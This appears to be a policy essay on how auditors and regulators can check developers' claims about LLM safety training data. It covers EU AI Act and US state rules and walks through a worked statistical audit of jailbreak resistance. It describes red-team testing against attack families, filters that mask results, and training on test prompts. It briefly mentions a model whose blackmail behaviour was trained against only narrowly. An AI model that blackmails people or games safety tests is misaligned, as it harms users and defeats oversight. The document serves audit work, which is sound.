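A provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public training data of its type, such as text. If a developer's public text datasets came to 1 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 30 billion. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 262 million tokens, so a developer could train on all of them without naming the dataset.

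The template also requires a little more detail about where data came from. Providers must name any model on the market whose output they trained on directly, including models that supplied feedback for reinforcement learning. They must also describe in general terms any data they commissioned people to label. A reader may learn that an older model wrote some of the training data, but not whether it wrote the refusals. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can fine a provider for an inadequate summary. But it will not check whether the provider used particular content, so it won't settle a dispute about one safety dataset this way.

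Providers must also keep technical documentation, which the public doesn't see. *Annex XI* to the European Union's AI Act lists what this documentation must include, such as the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and the number of data points. For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, providers must add a detailed description of their adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. This requirement comes closer than any other in the table to covering safety training data, but it doesn't explicitly call for a list of attacks.

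The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models recommends just 400 words on the main stages of training and 300 on how the provider obtained, selected and annotated its data. The AI Office receives this information only if it asks, and it can ask only for the items it strictly needs.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request a provider's documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance. A request for safety training examples could qualify, but the Commission would have to explain its purpose and link it to one of the provider's legal duties. Providers face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

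*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, either when the information it has gathered is insufficient to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out the details. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission may require access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, even beyond what the provider's own employees have. It may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, and it may require the provider to switch off logging so that the provider can't record the tests.

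The regulation's list of examples doesn't include training data, but the list is open-ended. An evaluator with this access could bypass a filter or remove a hidden system prompt, and so rule out two explanations that black-box controls can't. To find out what the safety data contained, the Commission would probably do better to request the records under Article 91.

### What American states require

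California's AB 2013 is the only one of the four state laws that directly addresses training data. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines training to include fine-tuning, so it covers safety examples. Developers must post a "high-level" summary with twelve items, including the sources of the datasets, the number of data points, the types of labels and whether the developer used synthetic data. They can give the number of data points in general ranges, and the law doesn't require a separate figure for safety data. The law firm Crowell points out in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism.

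California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law concern how large developers manage catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing such risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments. These documents must describe safeguards and outside evaluations but need not describe training data.

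New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same pattern. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also lets a state office consider additional reporting requirements that would serve safety and transparency. New York could therefore try to require more disclosure about safety data without passing a new law.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Whether these include safety training data will probably depend on what the developer has promised. If its safety framework lists training against jailbreaks as a safeguard, the auditor has a good reason to ask for records of that training. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi,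 Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. The auditor must also report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, and the developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. In New York, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A claim about safety training can therefore have legal consequences even if the data behind it stays secret. A false claim to have trained a model against disguised requests for help with biological weapons might violate these laws, but a similar claim about insults probably wouldn't.

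### How much evidence each use needs

How sure an auditor should be before acting depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that there is a problem, *A* the cost of acting when there is none (a false positive), and *M* the cost of missing a real problem (a false negative). Acting has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*)*A* < *pM*, or *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

Suppose an auditor doubts a company's claim that it trained a model against role-play attacks. To test the claim, the auditor needs the model's results on new role-play prompts, its results on harmful requests disguised in other ways for comparison, and controls for rival explanations such as filters. An auditor who wrongly rejects the claim accuses an honest company, which could lose customers and face an investigation, while one who wrongly accepts it lets customers rely on protection that may not exist.

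If a wrongful accusation is ten times as bad as missing a false claim, the auditor should be at least 10/11, or about 91%, sure before making an accusation. In the earlier illustration, a high attack success rate lowered the probability of coverage from 0.4 to about 0.12. The auditor would then be 88% sure that the data lacked the attack family, slightly below that threshold. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders can't bound the rate of false accusations. This is another reason to hold back, because it means the 88% is itself uncertain.

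**Choosing what to demand.** Much weaker evidence can justify a request for documents or access. A needless request costs staff time and creates some risk of leaking trade secrets, while a missed one may leave a serious weakness in place. If the missed weakness costs twenty times as much, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The auditor mainly needs an unexplained result, and the explanations that remain open determine what to ask for:

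| Open question | Useful request |
|---|---|
| Did a filter or hidden instruction stop the attacks? | Access to the model without them |
| Did post-training cause the resistance? | The versions from before and after post-training |
| Did the developer use a particular dataset? | Token probabilities, and the version from before preference training |
| Did the developer train on the test prompts? | A search of the training data for those prompts and close variants |
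| Did the safety data cover an attack family? | A random sample of the safety data |

The last request can be small. If an attack family makes up 1% of the safety data, the chance that 300 randomly drawn examples include none of it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor could read those examples at the developer's office, so the company would not have to hand over the dataset. A family that makes up only 0.1% of the data would need about 3,000 examples for the same confidence, so a keyword search or a classifier would be more practical for rare attacks. The auditor must also draw the sample from the files that the training software read, because the company could otherwise assemble a more flattering collection.

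**Judging whether a benchmark score will hold.** A regulator may want to know whether a model that resists 98% of published attacks will resist new ones. The best evidence comes from testing it on new prompts matched to the published ones, such as those MLCommons keeps hidden, and on adaptive attacks and disguises invented after the model's release. Wrongly dismissing a good score delays a useful model or makes the developer repeat its tests, while wrongly trusting a bad one puts a vulnerable model into use. If the model could help someone cause mass harm, wrongly trusting the score is far worse, so a regulator should discount it on even fairly weak evidence that it won't hold.

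The regulator can make this judgment without knowing why the score was high. For instance, someone who knew nothing about Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data would have found its weakness by testing it in situations unlike the blackmail scenarios Anthropic trained it on.

### How much access auditors need

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, is the best-known argument for more access. They argue that auditors who can only query a system may miss failures, can't examine its components separately, and learn little about why it fails. With white-box access (to weights, activations and gradients), auditors can search for attacks more efficiently and fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities it normally doesn't show. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and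 tested the system, including its methods, data and internal evaluations.

This outside-the-box information is usually more useful than the weights for answering questions about safety training data. The result by Thudi and colleagues implies that an auditor can't prove what a developer trained a model on, even with complete access to the weights. A few hundred genuine training examples can show that the data covered an attack family, while thousands of test prompts can only make that more or less probable.

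Later work has dealt more with how to provide deeper access safely. *Securing External Deeper-than-Black-Box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses safeguards for evaluators who examine a model's internals remotely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it as separate needs. It proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The EU's new rules could provide something close to the highest level, but only to evaluators working for the Commission.

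Everyone else still depends on outside methods, which don't require the developer's cooperation. Researchers can start on the day a model comes out, and others can repeat their tests. Outside testers aren't fully independent, since a provider can close their accounts or give them a stricter model. But they can test statements that the public would otherwise have to take on trust.

Outside testing also provides a check on a developer's documents. The developer decides how to describe its training, and a description can be accurate but misleading. For example, a company might truthfully report that its data covered a family of attacks when it included only a handful of poor examples. A test could show that the model was still easy to attack.

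The strongest approach is to use outside tests to decide where to look, then find the answer in internal records. European law already allows for this. If a test result conflicts with a provider's documentation, the AI Office could use it to help show that the documentation is insufficient, which is one of the grounds for evaluating a model. The AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information if the panel gives good reasons, which outside tests could provide.

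### Objections to using inferences

Publishing an inference about missing safety data can help attackers, because a reader who learns that a model probably lacks training against one kind of disguise can skip the others. But skilled attackers can run the same tests, and keeping the result from the developer would leave the weakness in place. Auditors can reduce the risk by telling the developer first, waiting for a fix, and naming only the broad attack family in public. SB 53 similarly lets developers redact their own documents to protect public safety or cybersecurity, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

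Developers may also train on an auditor's tests once they have seen them. Any test sent through a company's ordinary service may end up in its logs, so a secret set of prompts can lose its value after one use. Auditors can write new prompts for each audit and hold some back, and the Commission can have logging switched off. Training on the tests can help users, since the benefit can carry over to new requests, as it did with HarmBench. It does harm when people still treat scores on those tests as a measure of safety.

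The most serious objection to inferring training data is that a regulator should care whether a model resists attacks, not why. This is largely right for decisions about whether to allow a release. A direct test on new attacks is better evidence of safety than a guess about the training data, so a regulator with limited money should pay for the test first.

The cause of a model's resistance still matters when the conditions of use change. If the resistance comes from a filter, a customer who runs the model without the filter gets no protection. If it comes from narrow training on known disguises, it may fail against a new one. The cause also matters when the developer has made a public claim about it, since regulators can't enforce a ban on misleading statements if nobody can check them. Outside these cases, an auditor should probably report how the model performs and leave out the training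 data.

### A worked audit of one claim

Suppose a company says that it trained its model against attack family X and that its previous model had no such training, which gives an auditor a useful comparison. The auditor starts with black-box access and may ask for records later. All the figures below are invented.

1. **Define the claim.** The auditor asks which disguises the company counts as X, which version of the model it means, and whether its training data contained X or it only tested for X. The auditor also records in advance which results would count for and against the claim.
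2. **Write the prompts.** The auditor writes 200 new harmful requests and 200 harmless ones on related subjects. Each appears in plain form, in X, and in three other disguises newly invented for the audit. The auditor uses at least 20 different wordings of X, so that no single template decides the result.
3. **Run the tests.** Both models receive all the prompts in random order through the developer service, with the same system prompt and at each available reasoning setting. The auditor saves every response, including empty ones, and repeats a fixed set of prompts at intervals to detect updates.
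4. **Score the responses.** Two judge models score everything. People label a random sample without knowing which model wrote each response.
5. **Compare the changes.** The auditor checks whether resistance to X improved more than resistance to the other disguises.
6. **Ask for records.** The auditor requests 300 randomly drawn examples from the safety data.

The first five steps produce these results:

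| Measure | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 2% | 1% |
| Harmful answers to requests in X | 30% | 3% |
| Harmful answers to requests in the other disguises | 33% | 24% |
| Helpful answers to harmless requests in X | 94% | 92% |

The attack success rate fell by 27 percentage points for X and by 9 points for the other disguises, so 18 points of the improvement are specific to X. With 200 requests per figure, the margin of error on those 18 points is about 11 points, if the figures are independent. The new model still answers harmless requests in X, so it can interpret the disguise and hasn't learned to refuse everything in X. None of the responses is empty or obviously from a filter, but a filter that writes ordinary-looking refusals could still be producing some of them.

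Because the company made its claim publicly and could face penalties for lying, the auditor gives it a prior probability of 0.7. Suppose a model trained on X would produce results like these 60% of the time, and a model without that training 15% of the time, through a filter, chance or generalization from other data. The likelihood ratio is 4, and the posterior is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.045), or about 0.90. The 60% and 15% are guesses, since nobody has trained enough large models with and without X to measure them. With a likelihood ratio of 2 the posterior would be 0.82, and with 8 it would be 0.95. The auditor could justifiably write:

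> The new model resisted attack family X much better than its predecessor did, and it improved more on X than on the other disguises we tested. These results support the company's claim that it trained the model against X. They do not establish what examples the company used, and we could not rule out an external filter as the cause of the improvement.

An auditor could not claim from these results to have confirmed that the company trained the model on X. Claiming that the model is safe against X would be even less justified, because the test found a 3% failure rate and included no adaptive attacks.

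If the success rate of X had instead stayed at 28%, the result would count against the claim. Suppose such a result has probability 0.1 if the company trained on X and 0.5 if it didn't. The probability that the claim is true would then fall from 0.7 to about 0.32. The auditor would be 68% sure that it was false, which is far above the 5% threshold for requesting records but well below the 91% threshold for an accusation. The auditor could write, "We found no sign that training against X had made the model more resistant to it," since the company might still have trained on X and done it badly.

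Suppose that in the sixth step, the auditor finds that 12 of the 300 examples from the new model's safety data use X. The estimated share of the data that uses X is then about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 7%. If the auditor has confirmed that the company trained the model on those files, the auditor can now report that the company's safety training data included examples of X. To report that these examples caused the improvement, the auditor would need the company to train comparable models with and without the examples, preferably several of each, and to test all the models on the same prompts.
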